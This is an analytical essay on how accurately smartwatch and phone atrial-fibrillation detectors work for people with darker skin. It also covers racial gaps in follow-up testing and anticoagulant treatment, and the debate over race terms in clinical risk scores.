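People with dark skin accounted for 9% of the AF recordings but almost half of those the software missed. Specificity was the same in all three groups, so the software did not give more false alarms on dark skin. Lower sensitivity on dark skin also explains the difference in sensitivity between the American participants (95.1%) and the Belgian ones (98.0%). Of the 32 dark-skinned participants, 31 were in the United States, and without their recordings the American figure would be about 98% too.

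### What five people can show

The interval of 65.7% to 89.8% is too narrow because it treats the 49 recordings as independent. Participants with AF contributed between nine and ten usable recordings each on average, so the 49 recordings came from about five people, tested on different phones minutes apart. If the software misclassifies a person's pulse wave on one phone, it will probably do so on the next.

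All ten misses could have come from one person, if the software got every one of that person's recordings wrong. It would then have recognised AF in four of the five dark-skinned people, and the 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to more than 99%. Chance could easily explain such a result. If the software always misread the signals of two of the 60 people with AF, for reasons unrelated to skin colour, at least one of those two would be among the five dark-skinned people about one time in six.

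At the opposite extreme, the software could have missed two recordings from each of the five people. That would be much stronger evidence of a problem with dark skin, because all five would be unlikely to have some other peculiarity. A count of misses per participant would show which case is closer to the truth. Sollee and colleagues analyzed the results per recording, but they offer the data to other researchers on request, if FibriCheck agrees.

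Body mass is another possible explanation. Sensitivity was 93.7% in people with a BMI of 30 or more and 98.2% in the others, so 15 of the 21 misses were in the heavier group. Ten of the 21 came from dark-skinned people, so between four and ten came from people who were both dark-skinned and obese. The study did not analyse skin tone and BMI together.

Another reason for caution is that sensitivity was also lower in people who had had a stroke (89.9%) than in those who had not (97.4%). The paper's abstract reports reduced sensitivity in people with darker skin and higher BMI, but lists stroke among the conditions that did not affect performance. The stroke figure comes from about 79 recordings of roughly eight people, and the dark-skin figure from fewer. It makes sense to take the dark-skin gap more seriously because optical theory gives a reason to expect it, which is not true of the stroke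 gap, but the data alone don't clearly support treating the two differently.

The study's design made this weakness likely. Sollee and colleagues aimed for a sample in which half the participants had AF and 15–20% had skin of type IV or darker. They reached 20% for skin tone, but only a quarter of participants had AF. They had calculated that 114 recordings were enough to measure accuracy across all participants. They raised the target to 250 people to allow for subgroup analyses, but didn't calculate how many dark-skinned people with AF an analysis by skin tone would need.

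### Why technician review helped

A FibriCheck technician also classified every recording, without seeing the software's answer or anything about the patient. Using the technician's answer whenever the two disagreed reduced the misses on dark skin from ten to three and raised sensitivity from 79.6% to 93.8%.

The technician worked from the same light signal as the software, so most of the missed recordings contained enough information to recognise AF despite the effect of melanin. The misses more likely came from how the software classified the signal, perhaps because its training data included few recordings like these. If so, retraining could fix much of the problem without a new sensor. Sollee and colleagues counted an "unclassified" result during AF as a miss, so some of the ten may not have been confident errors.

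Signal loss also seems to have been small. The published percentages imply that the analysis included about 297 of the 320 recordings that the 32 dark-skinned participants could have made. Even if the software rejected all the missing recordings for poor quality, the loss would be only 7%. When Selder and colleagues tested FibriCheck on Fitbit watches, it rejected 25% of recordings. But the phone users could try three times, while a watch that checks in the background cannot prompt the wearer to hold still and try again.

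Technician review can take up to 48 hours, and it lowered overall specificity from 99.3% to 98.7%. In a population where 6% have AF, that drop would reduce PPV from 90% to 83%. Specificity on dark skin did not change. A single technician read the recordings, so the study did not measure how much results vary between readers.

The results don't transfer directly to watches. The pad of the finger usually has much less melanin than the wrist and gives a strong pulse, and the participants were sitting or lying still under supervision. These conditions should make the phone test easier on dark skin, so a watch running the same software could do worse. But the low melanin in the fingertip also makes it less likely that melanin caused the gap, and Fitzpatrick type doesn't measure the fingertip's colour.

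### The Verily Study Watch

The only published figure for a watch's sensitivity by race comes from the Verily Study Watch, a prescription device made by a sister company of Google. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Continuous, Real-Time Detection* (2023), Poh, Battisti and colleagues tested it on people who already had paroxysmal (intermittent) AF. Participants wore the watch and an ECG patch at home for two weeks. The watch's neural network classified each 15-minute interval, and the researchers compared its results with the patch's. They analysed 91,857 intervals from 111 people, who wore the watch for a median of 18 hours a day.

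Overall sensitivity was 96.1% (95% confidence interval 92.7% to 98.0%) and specificity was 98.1%. Li and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 67.5% in Black participants and 97.2% in white participants, so the watch missed about a third of the AF intervals in Black participants and about one in 35 in white participants.

The gap is about 30 percentage points, but its precision is unknown. The average participant contributed more than 800 intervals, and someone who is often in AF contributes far more AF intervals than someone with one short episode, so one person can dominate a small group's result. Suppose four Black participants had 25 AF intervals each and the watch detected 97 of the 100, while a fifth had a loose strap and 300 AF intervals, of which the watch detected 173. The group's sensitivity would be 270 out of 400, or 67.5%, even though the watch detected 97% of the AF intervals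 from the other four.

The FDA's clearance summary on Innolitics gives the participants' age, sex and region, but not their race or skin tone, and it gives only the overall accuracy. The number of Black participants was probably small. There would have been about 15 if their share had matched that of the American population, and only 13% of participants lived in the South, where more than half of Black Americans live.

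Hamid Ghanbari, the University of Michigan cardiologist who led the study, attributes the lower accuracy to the optical sensor. In an interview for *Smartwatch Could Reduce Fallout From False-Positive AFib Readouts* (Borfitz, 2024), he described a slight decrease in performance on darker skin compared with very light skin. The university's press release, *Clinical smart watch finds success at identifying atrial fibrillation* (Fromson, 2023), describes a decrease for some episodes of AF. A gap of 30 percentage points seems inconsistent with "slight", possibly because Ghanbari was comparing skin tones and Li and colleagues were comparing races. Some Black participants have lighter skin than some Hispanic or South Asian participants, and the groups are so small that moving one or two people between them could change the result a great deal.

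### When missed intervals matter

Ghanbari's main defence is that the watch still detected AF in every patient. Clinically important AF usually lasts a long time, so missing some intervals "does not affect the time to diagnosis". This is reasonable for a watch that prompts the user to take an ECG after any one suspicious interval. With a sensitivity of 67.5% per interval, the chance of missing all four intervals in a one-hour episode is about 1%, if misses are independent.

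The argument is weaker for watches that alert only after several irregular readings. The table applies the two Verily sensitivities to three alert rules, assuming the wearer is in AF throughout and each reading detects or misses it independently of the others.

| Needed for an alert | 67.5% per reading | 97.2% per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 4 readings | 99% | over 99% |
| At least 5 of 6 readings, as in Apple's rule | 37% | 99% |
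| 11 readings in a row, as in Fitbit's rule | 1% | 73% |

These are the chances on a single attempt, and a long episode gives the watch many attempts. The real gap will also be smaller if failures cluster. Nobody has shown that an Apple or Fitbit watch has a sensitivity of 67.5% per reading in any group. But a company whose watch needs five or eleven readings to trigger an alert can't use the Verily result to argue that missed readings are harmless.

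Missed intervals also matter when the Study Watch is used to estimate AF burden, the share of time a person spends in AF. Doctors can use burden to judge whether a treatment is working. Poh and colleagues found that the watch's estimate differed from the patch's by only 0.8 percentage points on average. But if the watch misses a third of a patient's AF, a true burden of 12% will appear as about 8%, plus any false alarms. If such errors occurred only in a small group, they would barely change the average across all participants.

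### What manufacturers have tested

Apple ran a larger comparison before it released its first AF alerts, analysing 1.3 million tachograms from 1,124 people. It measured skin tone with both the Fitzpatrick scale and an instrument that records skin lightness at the wrist. Nearly 5% of participants had type VI skin. Apple reports no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity across skin types. In its 2018 decision, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA refers to "no clinically relevant difference" between the darkest and lightest skin and concludes that the software needed no changes to account for skin tone.

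This is the best evidence that a consumer watch can work equally well on all skin tones. It covers more people than the FibriCheck and Verily studies together, and Apple measured skin colour where the sensor sits. But neither document gives the sensitivity for any skin type or the number of people with AF in each. Apple's early development studies included about 2,300 people without AF and 500 with it. If the skin-tone test had the same mix, only about ten people with type VI skin had AF. Even if a watch missed AF in one in five such people, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no misses among ten of them.

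Apple's comparison also covers only tachograms that the watch saved. The watch saves a tachogram only when it has picked up enough pulse beats and, according to the FDA document, discards the rest. The comparison therefore probably shows that the software judges usable tachograms equally well on all skin tones, not that dark-skinned wearers get as many of them. Apple has since replaced the software.

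The FDA cleared the tested version of FibriCheck in June 2024. The summary on Innolitics cites the same trial of 252 enrolled patients, lists a "skin tone quality verification" among the laboratory tests, and states that the trial raised no concerns about safety or effectiveness. It does not include the 79.6% sensitivity on dark skin, which was published 17 months after the clearance, or show whether the FDA's reviewers saw that figure.

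Verily planned a better test for a later device, the Verily Watch Cardio. According to MedPath, the trial's listed outcomes include sensitivity and specificity by race and by skin tone, and an analysis of how far missing data could change the results. But the trial register on Veeva shows no participants in what appears to be the same study, so it probably never took place.

### Results from outside the United States

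Studies in East Asia generally report high accuracy. In *Validation of Single Centre Pre-Mobile Atrial Fibrillation Apps for Continuous Monitoring*, Chinese researchers tested two watches and a wristband on 361 people and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 99%. They excluded 12 people with poor pulse signals, and the participants started each measurement themselves. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* reports a positive predictive value of 92% for the Huawei Heart Study, a much larger Chinese screening project, and 84% for the Apple Heart Study.

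The PPV figures don't show that the watches work better on Chinese wearers, because the two projects used different devices and AF may have been more common in one than in the other. PPV also reflects only the people who received an alert, so researchers have to monitor everyone with an ECG to find AF that the watch missed.

Smaller studies do this, but often in favourable conditions. In Seoul, Kwon, Hong and colleagues (2020) recorded 15 minutes of pulse signal from a ring before and after cardioversion, a procedure that restores a normal rhythm (*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using a Ring-Type Wearable Device (CardioTracker)*). The patients had persistent AF, so the researchers knew when to expect it, and the recordings were short. Detecting AF would be harder with a ring worn for weeks by people whose AF comes and goes.

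East Asian studies mostly include people with light or medium skin, and few include anyone with skin type V or VI. Their results fit the FibriCheck result for medium skin, where the software missed none of 68 recordings, but can't show what happens on darker skin. The studies also have no lighter-skinned or darker-skinned comparison group, so any difference between their results and American ones could come from the device, the patients or the setting. Studies in West Africa or southern India could recruit hundreds of people with dark skin much more easily than American hospitals can.

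### How large a study would need to be

A standard formula gives the number of people with AF that a study needs in each of two groups to detect a difference in sensitivity:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding one that does. A realistic value for p₁ is 88.6%, because version 2 of Apple's software alerted 124 of 140 people with AF, according to the clearance summary on Innolitics. For a gap of ten percentage points, p₂ is 78.6% and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.269 ÷ 0.01, or about 210 people.

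| True gap in sensitivity | People with AF needed in each group | Dark-skinned people to enrol if 25% have AF | Dark-skinned people to enrol if 3% have AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 30 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 20 points | 60 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 210 | 840 | 7,000 |
| 5 points | 750 | 3,000 | 25,000 |

The FibriCheck study had about five dark-skinned people with AF, and a study would need six times as many to reliably detect even a 30-point gap. Enrolling ordinary watch wearers is impractical for detecting all but the largest gaps because so few of them have AF. Recruiting people already diagnosed with AF, as Poh and colleagues did, is much cheaper, though some will have no episode during monitoring.

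A small study that finds no gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin is weak evidence that a watch works equally well on both. To test for equal performance, researchers choose the largest gap they would accept and calculate how many people they need to rule out a larger one. If the true sensitivity is 88.6% in both groups, a study needs about 125 people with AF in each group to rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points, and about 500 in each to rule out a gap of more than five.

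Repeated recordings from the same person add less information than recordings from new people. If each person contributes m recordings and the results within a person have a correlation of ρ, then n recordings give about as much information as n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 49 dark-skin recordings in the FibriCheck study are equivalent to about nine independent recordings. If each person's recordings always gave the same result, they would be equivalent to five, one per person.

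A large enough study would also need to measure skin colour with an instrument at the wrist, record BMI and strap fit to separate their effects, and count unreadable periods as well as wrong results. It would need to report type VI separately, because combining types V and VI could hide a problem limited to the darkest skin.

One such study would not cover every device. In the meta-analysis by Barrera and colleagues, pooled sensitivity was 96.6% for Samsung watches and 93.6% for Apple watches, but 65.6% for Fitbit (95% confidence interval 52.3% to 77.3%). The Fitbit figure appears to come from a single small study. The gap between brands is about as wide as the gap between Black and white participants in the Verily study. A result for one watch is therefore weak evidence about another, and a major software update can make a watch's earlier results obsolete.

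## What happens after an alert

An alert helps a wearer only if an ECG follows and, if the ECG shows AF, a doctor decides on treatment. In the two largest American trials, nearly four in five people who received an alert did not return a usable ECG recording. The Fitbit trial confirmed AF in 2.2% of the Black participants who received an alert and 7.7% of the white ones. About half of that gap arose because fewer Black participants had the ECG. The other half could be due to chance, because it depends on four people. Black patients diagnosed with AF are also somewhat less likely to receive anticoagulants.

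### From the alert to the ECG

Stanford University and Apple ran the Apple Heart Study from November 2017 to January 2019. Fitbit and Massachusetts General Hospital ran the Fitbit Heart Study in 2020 and early 2021. The devices are now old, and Apple has replaced the software it tested, but the trials still show what people do when they receive an alert.

Both trials followed up alerts without using clinics. A participant who received an alert booked a video visit with a trial doctor. The trial then mailed an ECG patch, which the participant wore for up to a week and mailed back. Fitbit participants could have a second visit to discuss the result, and received up to $50 for each visit. The table shows how many people remained at each step. The Apple figures come from *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021), a joint statement by heart-rhythm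 societies, and the Fitbit figures come from Lubitz and colleagues.

| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | about 419,000 | 455,699 |
| Received an alert | 2,161 (0.5%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Completed the first video visit | 945 | 1,671 |
| Returned a usable ECG patch | 450 | 1,057 |
| Had AF on the patch | 153 | 340 |
| AF as a share of usable patches | 34% | 32% |
| AF as a share of all alerts (yield) | 7.1% | 7.2% |

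In the Apple trial, 44% of those alerted completed the first visit, compared with 35% in the Fitbit trial, but a smaller share of those who completed the visit in the Apple trial went on to return a usable patch.

The delay between the alert and the patch probably also reduced the number of confirmed cases, because AF comes and goes. Half of the Fitbit alerts came from pulse data recorded in the month before the person enrolled. People with these alerts started wearing the patch an average of 32 days after the alert, compared with 16 days for the others.

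### How often the alerts were right

In the Fitbit trial, 241 of the 1,057 people with usable patches received another alert while wearing one, so researchers could check the alert against the ECG. Cardiologists could not judge the ECG for 16 of them. Among the other 225, the ECG showed AF in 221, a PPV of 98.2% (95% confidence interval 95.5% to 99.5%). Counting all 16 unreadable cases as false alerts would lower the PPV to 92%. In the Apple trial, the ECG showed AF in 72 of 86 people, a PPV of 84%. Fitbit's stricter alert rule may explain its higher PPV, but the trials also recruited different people.

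Both figures are probably too high for a first alert in an ordinary wearer. Everyone who wore a patch had already received one alert, so AF was more common among them than among wearers in general, which raises PPV. Lubitz and colleagues acknowledge this.

PPVs in the trial were similar for men and women, for older and younger people, and for people with different stroke risk scores. Merid and Volpe criticise the lack of PPVs by race, but these would have meant little because only 24 Black participants returned a usable patch. At the trial's overall rate, five or six of them would have received another alert while wearing it.

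### Who completes the first visit

In the Apple trial, Black, Hispanic and Asian participants were less likely than white participants to complete the first video visit after an alert. *Racial and Ethnic Representation and Study Engagement* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,044 participants who had received an alert, adjusting for demographic characteristics and other illnesses. The odds of completing the visit, relative to white participants, were 0.61 for Black participants (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.94), 0.62 for Hispanic participants (0.40 to 0.95) and 0.40 for Asian participants (0.23 to 0.66). If 44% of white participants completed the visit, the rate in the whole trial, these ratios correspond to about 32% of Black, 33% of Hispanic and 24% of Asian participants. The sensor is an unlikely cause of the difference, because everyone in the comparison had already received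 an alert.

Among those who completed the visit, Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the odds of returning the patch. The obstacle may therefore be arranging a video visit with an unfamiliar doctor, not the test itself. But judging by the width of the confidence interval for Black participants, only about 100 of them received an alert, so about 30 would have completed the visit, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

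### Confirmed AF by race in the Fitbit trial

Because diagnostic yield also counts alerted people who never had an ECG, it is the product of two shares:

yield = share of alerted people tested × share of tested people with AF

In the Fitbit trial, 22.4% of participants who received an alert were tested, and 32.2% of those tested had AF, for a yield of 7.2% of those alerted. A group can have a low yield because few of its alerted members were tested, because few of those tested had AF, or both.

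Li and colleagues reported yields of 2.2% for Black and 7.7% for white participants, and noted that the trial published no statistical test of the difference. The underlying counts come from the table of participants' characteristics in Lubitz and colleagues' main paper. That table also gives the number of usable patches in each group, so the two shares can be separated.

| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
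|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 23,874 | 333,496 | 35,268 | 13,029 |
| Received an alert | 180 (0.75%) | 3,812 (1.14%) | 166 (0.47%) | 69 (0.53%) |
| Returned a usable patch | 24 | 906 | 31 | 5 |
| Had AF on the patch | 4 | 293 | 10 | 3 |
| Share of alerted people tested | 13% | 24% | 19% | 7% |
| Share of tested people with AF | 17% | 32% | 32% | 60% |
| Yield | 2.2% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 4.3% |

At the trial's overall yield, 180 alerts would produce about 13 confirmed cases. If Black participants had 0.61 times the overall odds of completing the first visit, roughly the gap in the Apple trial, 25% of them would complete it, compared with 35% overall. If every later step then went as it did for everyone else, 180 alerts would produce about nine confirmed cases.

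The actual loss was greater. At the overall return rate, about 40 of the 180 would have returned a usable patch, but only 24 did. If 32% of those 24 had AF, the trial would have found about eight cases, but it found four.

The gap in testing is unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who received an alert, the share tested was 10 percentage points lower in Black than in white participants, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 16 points. The gap in AF among those tested is much less certain. If the true share in Black participants were 32%, the same as in white participants, a group of 24 would contain four or fewer cases about 7% of the time. The confidence interval for four out of 24 runs from 5% to 37%, which includes 32%.

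If the lower share of AF is real, a noisier signal on dark skin could explain it by causing more false alerts, although the FibriCheck phone study found no loss of specificity on dark skin. Black participants could also have had shorter or rarer episodes, which a week-long patch would miss more often, or could have waited longer for the patch.

The people who were never tested probably had far more cases of AF than the trial confirmed. Of the 180 Black participants with an alert, 156 had no usable patch. If a patch would have shown AF in 17% to 32% of them, that is 26 to 50 people, compared with four confirmed cases. This assumes that the untested people resembled the tested ones.

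The table also shows that Black participants received alerts at about two-thirds of the rate for white participants. Less AF, more missed AF or a younger group of wearers could each explain this. The counts are not adjusted for age, although 3.6% of participants aged 65 or over received an alert, compared with 0.7% of younger ones.

### Illness and outside doctors

Illness may explain part of the gap in testing. Only 7 of the 144 alerted people with heart failure and 5 of the 94 with a previous stroke returned a usable patch, about 5% of each group, compared with 22% of everyone alerted. Some of them probably called a cardiologist they already had. The trial also turned away 142 people at the first visit because they already had an AF diagnosis or took anticoagulants. If the Black participants had more heart disease, the same reasons would have lowered their testing rate. But illness probably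 doesn't explain the whole gap, because Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for it in the Apple trial and still found one.

Many people also took their alert to a doctor outside the trial. Among those who skipped the Fitbit video visit and answered a survey 90 days after the alert, the most common reason for skipping was that they had discussed the alert with their own doctor. Of those who skipped the visit and answered the survey at the end of the trial, 198 (27%) reported a new AF diagnosis, as did 256 people who had attended the visit. These 454 reported diagnoses are more than the 340 cases confirmed by the trial's patches, even though only a third of those alerted answered the survey.

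Similarly, Stanford Medicine (2019) reports that 76% of survey respondents who received an alert in the Apple trial had contacted either the trial's doctors or their own.

Yield therefore partly measures how many people used the trial's own route to a diagnosis. If Black participants who skipped the visit saw their own doctors as often as white participants who skipped it, the racial gap in diagnoses would be smaller than the gap in yield. If these Black participants were less likely to have a regular doctor, care outside the trial would narrow the gap less. Lubitz and colleagues do not report the survey answers by race.

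### Treatment after diagnosis

Not everyone with confirmed AF needs anticoagulants. In the Fitbit trial, only 30% of people with confirmed AF had a CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score of at least 2 for men or 3 for women, the usual level for recommending the drugs. In the final survey, about 270 people with an alert reported starting an anticoagulant, more than half the number who reported a diagnosis. Doctors therefore probably treated some people at lower risk.

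The trials don't show whether doctors treated Black and white wearers alike after an alert, but hospital records show a difference in treatment among AF patients in general. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Anticoagulation for Atrial Fibrillation by Sex* (Tate, White and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 108,999 patients in the Mass General Brigham hospital system in New England as of October 2022. The table gives the share with a current anticoagulant prescription, and low stroke risk means a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 0 or 1.

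| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 62.5% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| High stroke risk | 67.2% | 62.2% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Low stroke risk | 33.9% | 25.1% | 24.4% | 22.2% |

After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, stroke risk and bleeding risk, Black patients had 0.84 times the odds of having a prescription that white patients had (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.91). If 62.5% of white patients have a prescription, about 58% of otherwise similar Black patients would have one. Among patients at high stroke risk, who stand to gain most, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.89, which corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than the one in testing after a Fitbit alert.

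The larger raw gap in anticoagulant use among low-risk patients is harder to call undertreatment. The Black patients in that group had a median age of 51 and the white patients 60, and the gap was no longer significant after adjustment. Tate and colleagues also point out that guidelines suggest doctors consider leaving out anticoagulants at this risk level, so some of the 34% of white patients taking them may not need them.

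Tate and colleagues describe a "double hit" for Black women because women and Black patients are each less likely to receive the drugs. The evidence for a combined effect is weak. The adjusted ratio between Black and white patients was 0.82 among women and 0.86 among men, a difference well within the margin of error. The apparent disadvantage of women may also be partly an artefact. Among white patients, women were slightly more likely than men to have a prescription (63.4% against 61.8%). Adjusting for the stroke score makes women appear undertreated because the score gives them an extra point, so a woman with the same score as a man has fewer other risk factors.

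The study has other limits. All the patients came from one hospital system, only 2.5% were Black, and the records don't show whether a patient had refused the drug or why a doctor had not prescribed it.

Black patients who took an anticoagulant were also less likely to have one of the newer drugs instead of warfarin, an older drug that requires regular blood tests (adjusted odds ratio 0.83). This kind of gap may be closing. *Pharmacoequity in Anticoagulation Among Medicare Patients With Venous Thromboembolism* covers 204,679 older Americans with blood clots in the veins or lungs, a different condition that doctors treat with the same drugs. Black patients were less likely than white ones to start on a newer drug from 2013 to 2018, but not from 2019 to 2022. The two results are compatible because Tate and colleagues counted all current prescriptions, including those written years earlier.

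Racial differences in stroke risk remain among patients with diagnosed AF. *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Stroke and Mortality Outcomes* followed 157,332 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system whose AF began between 2014 and 2022. Black patients had a 14% higher risk of stroke than white patients after adjustment. The gap narrowed as the researchers accounted for differences in doctors, facilities and social circumstances, which suggests that care and living conditions contribute to it, as well as patients' health. However, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients had an 8% to 18% lower adjusted risk of death than white patients.

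### Who owns a device

Only people with a device can receive an alert. According to Google's *Health partners can now more easily access Fitbit heart data*, nearly 10 million people have turned on Fitbit's irregular rhythm alerts. Google gives no breakdown by race, and studies of device ownership have had conflicting results.

The largest recent study, *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* (Carrier and Navalta, 2026), analysed 633,547 participants in the All of Us research programme. Fitbit records existed for 4.1% of Black and 10.3% of white participants, and the adjusted odds of having a record were 0.38 times as high for Black participants. Hispanic participants had 1.25 times the adjusted odds of non-Hispanic participants.

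But a Fitbit record in this database is an imperfect measure of owning a wearable, because it exists only if a participant shared Fitbit data with the programme. Owners of other brands aren't counted. The programme also gave free Fitbits to some people from underrepresented communities, which should have narrowed the gap. This may also explain the unexpected finding that people from richer areas were less likely to have a record. Among Black participants, however, people from richer areas were more likely to have one.

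Surveys that ask people directly find far more owners and little sign of a Black–white gap. *Patterns of Ownership and Usage of Wearable Devices in the United States* (Nagappan, Krasniansky and Knowles, 2024) found that 44.5% of a census-matched sample of 23,974 people owned a wearable. Carrier and Navalta note that Black, Hispanic and Asian people made up a larger share of the owners in that survey than of the non-owners. They also cite a survey of Duke University Health System patients in which 60% of white, 56% of Black, 62% of Asian and 67% of Hispanic respondents owned a device, with no significant difference between groups. Black Americans therefore probably own wearables about as often as white Americans, but the surveys don't show whether their devices can check for AF or have the alerts turned on.

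The larger difference may be in who takes part in research. Black people made up 5% of the Fitbit trial's participants and 8% of the Apple trial's, according to *Screening for Atrial Fibrillation Using Digital Health*, compared with about 13% of the American population. Recruiting online hasn't solved this. *Direct to participant enrollment in a virtual trial* reports that Heartline, a later randomised trial involving the Apple Watch, invited people directly through several channels. It recruited more women than cardiology trials usually do and reached rural areas, but was less successful at recruiting a racially and ethnically diverse group.

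## Arguments for and against adjusting for race or skin tone

Critics of race terms in medicine argue that the terms treat the effects of racism as a biological trait and steer care away from Black patients. Defenders reply that any variable that improves a prediction improves care, whatever it stands for. For AF risk scores the critics have the better case, because the scores are built from diagnoses made in routine care, which probably miss more AF in Black patients. Watch alerts are different because researchers can check them against an ECG, and software can measure the quality of the light signal instead of using race as a stand-in for it. But even with a perfect measure of signal quality, designers would have to choose between missing more AF in people with weak signals and sending them more false alerts.

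### The case against race terms

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) examined race-adjusted calculators from eight areas of medicine. A heart-failure score from the American Heart Association adds three points to the predicted risk of death for any patient who is not Black. Doctors are supposed to consult it when deciding whom to refer to a cardiologist, so a lower score can mean less care. A kidney-stone score gives patients who are not Black 3 of a possible 13 points, although a later study found that race did not predict stones. In a surgical calculator, by contrast, recording a low-risk bypass patient as Black instead of white raises the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%, which could lead a surgeon to advise against the operation. A race term can therefore reduce the care Black patients receive whether it raises or lowers their estimated risk, because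 high risk brings more treatment in some settings and rules it out in others.

The developers of these calculators mostly followed ordinary statistical practice. They looked for characteristics that correlated with the outcome, found that race was one, and kept it. Vyas and colleagues object that the correlation doesn't show what race is a proxy for. Genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them, so they think racial differences in large datasets often reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. In those cases, a race term does nothing about the cause, and it adds to the disadvantage if it discourages doctors from offering a test.

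Developers also choose which correlations to use. One calculator predicts whether a vaginal birth will succeed after a caesarean. In the data behind it, success was correlated with race, ethnicity, marital status and type of insurance, but of these the calculator includes only race and ethnicity.

Vyas and colleagues don't want doctors to ignore race, and they accept that a race term might be justified if it tracked a real genetic difference. They would test any race correction by whether robust evidence supports it, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and whether it would relieve or worsen health inequities. The race term in CHARGE-AF, the AF risk score, does poorly on these tests. The evidence for it comes from large cohorts but includes only diagnosed AF. Black Americans have fewer premature atrial beats, which could plausibly explain part of the racial difference in AF.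 The term also lowers the estimated risk for Black patients, who then qualify for less monitoring.

In *Abolish race correction*, legal scholar Roberts (2021) argues that the harms of race correction, such as delayed referral for a kidney transplant, outweigh any extra precision. She also argues that Europeans invented race to justify conquest and slavery, so doctors cannot separate a neutral medical use of race from the racist one. Roberts began to look into race correction when her daughter's blood test came back with two kidney results, one for people who are not African American and a higher one for African Americans. The formula could not account for Roberts's father being the son of white Welsh and German immigrants.

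Roberts doesn't quantify either the harms or the precision, so her conclusion depends on how much weight a reader gives each. One of her main examples, the undertreatment of Black patients' pain, comes from doctors' false beliefs about Black bodies, not from a formula. It is good evidence that racial thinking in medicine does damage, but weak evidence of how much harm a particular race term does.

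### The case for race terms

The economist Charles Manski came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2021), he argues that removing race from risk scores would harm patients of all races. His argument rests on a mathematical result. Suppose a doctor groups patients who share the same characteristics and gives each group the care with the best average outcome. Dividing the groups further, for example by race, can never make the average outcome worse, and it improves it whenever the best care differs between the new groups.

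Manski uses this result to answer the critics, arguing that neither the cause of a racial difference nor whether race is social or biological matters for prediction. Doctors, for example, ask about breast cancer in a patient's mother and sisters without knowing how much of the shared risk comes from genes and how much from environment. Manski also sees nothing unfair in a doctor doing the best possible for each patient given what the doctor knows. *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions* (2023), which Manski wrote with two colleagues, extends the result to a two-period model in which prevention can also target the systemic causes of disease.

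The proof assumes that the estimates for each group are accurate, which is the point in dispute for AF. Suppose a clinic offers monitoring to anyone with at least a 5% risk of AF, the level at which the benefits of monitoring equal its costs. Among patients of the same age and health, 80% are white and 20% are Black, and medical records show AF in 6% of the white patients and 4% of the Black patients. A score that includes race assigns each group its recorded rate, so the clinic monitors only the white patients. A score that omits race assigns everyone 5.6%, so the clinic monitors everyone.

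If the records are right, the score with race is better, because it spares Black patients a test that would do them more harm than good. But the records and both scores would be exactly the same if the true rate were 6% in both groups and doctors had missed a third of the AF in Black patients. In that case the score without race would be better, because using the score with race would deprive Black patients of a worthwhile test. Telling the two situations apart requires monitoring everyone in the same way, and studies that have done so have produced conflicting estimates of the true difference.

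Manski is aware of this problem and quotes other researchers' advice to worry more about what an algorithm predicts than about which variables it uses. They write that if the outcome is a biased substitute for the real target, the algorithm will be biased whatever its inputs. This is true, but the inputs still affect how the error is distributed among patients. In the second situation above, the score without race slightly underestimates AF for everyone (5.6% instead of 6%), while the score with race is exactly right for white patients and much too low for Black patients.

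Briggs (2022), in *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, replied to Manski that race is not just another variable but a proxy for many other factors, which in many cases are more likely to be social or economic than biological. This matters for accuracy as well as ethics, because a correlation is enough for prediction in the population that produced it, but a race term that reflects American living conditions may be wrong for a Black patient in London, or for a Black American twenty years later.

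Another objection is that doctors who use race encourage people to believe that race is real. Jones, who wrote the 2020 article with Vyas and Eisenstein, argues this in The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*. Manski and a co-author, John Mullahy, responded that they think race is needed only until researchers can measure the things it stands for, such as exposure to pollution.

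Manski (2025) returned to the debate in *What is the general Welfare?* and described the evidence on several of the critics' claims as scant. Nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities, and few researchers have measured how removing race changes those disparities.

### How many decisions a race term changes

The disagreement may matter less in practice than either side suggests. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) compared established race-based risk models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer with versions that remove race by averaging each model's estimates across racial groups. The two versions would give between 95% and 98% of people the same recommendation.

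The people whose recommendation changed also had little to gain or lose. Coots and colleagues count the benefit of treating someone who has the disease as 1 and subtract t for each person treated, where t is the risk at which treatment is just worthwhile. The expected gain from treating a person with risk r is then r − t, which is close to zero for anyone whose risk is near t. For cardiovascular disease, the model without race provided a benefit worth 388 successfully treated cases per 10,000 people, and using race added two.

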